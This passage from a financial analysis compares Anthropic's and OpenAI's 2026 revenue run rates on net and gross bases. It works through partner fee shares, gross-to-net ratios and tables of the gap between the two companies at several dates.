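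The $40 billion figure leaked in August was almost certainly net. Bloomberg described it as roughly double the level at the end of 2025, and the figures for that date, between $20 billion and $24 billion, were on OpenAI's own basis. OpenAI's recorded revenue for the third quarter also implies a pace of about $40 billion in mid-August. The leak could instead have been an old gross figure, since dividing the grossed-up $68 billion or $70 billion by the growth in the third quarter gives roughly $40 billion for the end of June, and someone could have passed that number to Bloomberg six weeks later.

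### July on a gross basis

The only evidence of OpenAI's gross sales is the pair of figures for September, $70 billion and $50 billion, which have a ratio of 1.4. Multiplying the $40 billion by 1.4 gives about $56 billion, $9 billion less than Anthropic's $65 billion.

Rounding alone could put the ratio anywhere from 1.36 (if the figures were really $68 billion and $50 billion) to 1.46 (if they were $70 billion and $48 billion). With a ratio in that range, OpenAI's gross run rate in August would have been between $54 billion and $58 billion.

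The ratio may also have changed between August and September. It would have been higher in August if OpenAI's own sales were growing faster than its partners', and there is some reason to think they were. Friar and OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, credited July's strong sales to the GPT-5.6 models, ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to Quartz. OpenAI presumably makes most of its ChatGPT Work and Codex sales directly.

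If partner sales did not grow from mid-August to the end of September, the partners would already have been keeping the full $20 billion a year in August, and OpenAI's gross run rate would have been $60 billion. Anthropic would still have led by $5 billion. OpenAI would have been ahead only if partner sales of its models shrank while the rest of its business grew rapidly, or if the $70 billion excluded a large part of those sales.

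Anthropic is again ahead when both companies are compared on the same date. OpenAI's $35 billion at the end of July becomes about $49 billion on a gross basis, $16 billion less than Anthropic's run rate.

Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg comparison in which Anthropic's run rate was more than 50% above OpenAI's. Putting both figures on the same basis, with OpenAI's kept at $40 billion net, reduces that lead to about 35% net or 16% gross.

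### Near parity in late September

By the end of September, OpenAI's grossed-up run rate was $68 billion to $70 billion. Anthropic's was about $71 billion, by the calculation from its November filing. Customers were therefore spending almost as much on OpenAI's models as on Anthropic's. Anthropic's recorded revenue for the quarter fits $71 billion better than a figure near $75 billion, which is where a steady rise from $65 billion at the end of July to Sacra's estimate of $80 billion at the end of October would have put it.

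Anthropic still received considerably more of that money. After partners' fees of 17%, its run rate was about $59 billion, against just under $50 billion for OpenAI. The table uses the same fee rate and 1.4 ratio throughout. For October, it uses an assumed OpenAI run rate of $50 billion because the September and November figures were flat.

| Date | Basis | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
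|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of July (OpenAI: mid-August) | As reported | $65 billion | $40 billion | $25 billion |
| | Both net | $54 billion | $40 billion | $14 billion |
| | Both gross | $65 billion | $56 billion | $9 billion |
| End of September | As reported | $71 billion | $50 billion | $21 billion |
| | Both net | $59 billion | $50 billion | $9 billion |
| | Both gross | $71 billion | $70 billion | $1 billion |
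| End of October | As reported | $81 billion | $50 billion | $31 billion |
| | Both net | $67 billion | $50 billion | $17 billion |
| | Both gross | $81 billion | $70 billion | $11 billion |

A lead of $1 billion on figures this rough is a tie. OpenAI would have been ahead if its true ratio of gross to net sales were just above 1.42 instead of 1.4. At the other dates, it would have needed a ratio above 1.6. By the end of October, the gap was wide again on every basis.

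Anthropic leads when the comparison uses revenue for whole periods instead of run rates. Multiplying OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by 1.4 gives $14 billion, below Anthropic's $17 billion, because OpenAI reached the $50 billion pace only at the end of the quarter. For the first nine months of 2026, the same multiplication gives about $31 billion for OpenAI, about $2 billion less than Anthropic's revenue.

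Which company had more revenue over the twelve months to September depends on the accounting basis. On a net basis, Anthropic was narrowly ahead, with about $29 billion against OpenAI's $27 billion or $28 billion. Converting to a gross basis raises OpenAI's revenue to $38 billion or $39 billion, more than Anthropic's $35.3 billion. The gross result is shaky because it applies a ratio from September 2026 to sales from as early as October 2025. But it means that claims about Anthropic's lead over a full year need more care than claims about its lead in a single month or quarter.

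### Why the two conversions disagree

Both conversions remove the difference in method, but one leaves Anthropic $9 billion ahead of OpenAI at the end of September and the other leaves them about level. The results differ because the two companies' partners keep very different shares of the revenue from their sales.

The next table shows how customers' spending is divided between each company and its partners. For Anthropic, it uses the first-half averages, with 48% of revenue coming through partners, who take a cut of about 35%. For OpenAI, it uses Futurum's estimate that the company receives about 20 cents of each dollar of partner sales. If partners keep the other 80 cents, and that amounts to $20 billion a year, they sell $25 billion worth of OpenAI's models a year.

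| Annual pace at the end of September | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay in total | $71 billion | $70 billion |
| Sales made directly | $37 billion | $45 billion |
| Sales through partners | $34 billion | $25 billion |
| Partners keep | $12 billion | $20 billion |
| Developer receives | $59 billion | $50 billion |
| Developer records as revenue | $71 billion | $50 billion |

Anthropic's partners sell more than OpenAI's but keep less money. Converting Anthropic's revenue to a net basis therefore removes $12 billion, while converting OpenAI's to a gross basis adds $20 billion. If both companies' partners kept the same amount, the gap between the companies' revenues would be the same on either basis.

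On these estimates, OpenAI's direct sales to customers were also higher than Anthropic's, at $45 billion a year against $37 billion. That result depends heavily on the estimate that OpenAI receives 20 cents of each dollar its partners sell. If it received half of each dollar, its partners would have to sell $40 billion to keep $20 billion, and OpenAI's direct sales would be only $30 billion.

The 80% that Microsoft keeps happens to be the share that Amazon and Google would have had to keep in July to erase Anthropic's lead. On OpenAI's terms with Microsoft, Anthropic's run rate would have been almost exactly $40 billion. This is a hypothetical, not an estimate of its revenue, but it shows that the size of the lead depends heavily on the kind of deal each company made.

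The deals differ in costs as well as revenue, because Anthropic pays for the computing behind its partner sales and OpenAI probably does not. Rijo reported that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were 48% of revenue in the second quarter, and Sacra notes that such costs include more than serving customers. If partner sales cost no more to serve than other sales, a $100 sale left Anthropic with more than $17 after computing and the partner's cut, close to the $20 that OpenAI would receive.

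A net basis therefore makes Anthropic look somewhat larger than OpenAI for the same amount of partner business, because Anthropic's share must cover a cost that OpenAI's does not. A gross basis errs the other way by counting $80 of every $100 that Microsoft sells as OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI never receives that $80 and may have little say over how Microsoft earns it.

### Could OpenAI record those sales gross?

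OpenAI could report the $70 billion as revenue only if it controlled the service that its partners' customers buy. It treats Microsoft as the principal, or main provider, on Azure, and Microsoft keeps most of the money, so OpenAI would probably have to renegotiate the contract to become the principal.

The $70 billion is therefore best understood as an estimate of what customers spend on OpenAI's models, not as revenue that OpenAI chose to leave out. Investors reasonably asked for it because customer spending is a good measure of demand and market share. But it doesn't measure how much money OpenAI has available to pay its suppliers.

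There is a better case for calling Anthropic's net figure revenue. If the Securities and Exchange Commission had rejected Anthropic's argument that it is the principal, the company's official revenue would have been close to the net figure. In June, Futurum advised investors to use net revenue in any case.

OpenAI's sales through Amazon complicate both conversions. If OpenAI already records them in full, its $50 billion is partly gross, and the net comparison should subtract Amazon's fees from it. Anthropic's net lead at the end of September would then exceed $9 billion. Nobody outside the companies knows how large those sales are.

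### What an exact conversion would require

The investors who tried to convert the figures in early October had too little information to do it accurately. 董 reports that Mark Luschini, chief investment strategist at Janney Montgomery Scott, told Bloomberg that investing is very difficult when such an important company is something of a black box.

Anthropic's filings have since removed much of the uncertainty about its side of the comparison. The main questions left are how much of its fees went to cloud companies and how fast the fees were rising. Neither uncertainty is large enough to put OpenAI ahead on a net basis. At the end of September, when OpenAI was closest, partners would have had to take about 30% of all Anthropic's revenue to bring it level with OpenAI. They took an average of 17% in the first half and perhaps 21% in the second quarter.

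The gross comparison rests on much weaker evidence, because OpenAI has not published its partners' sales. The 1.4 ratio comes from two rounded figures that unnamed sources gave the press, and nobody has explained which partners the higher figure includes. An exact conversion would require those sales for each partner and OpenAI's share of them.
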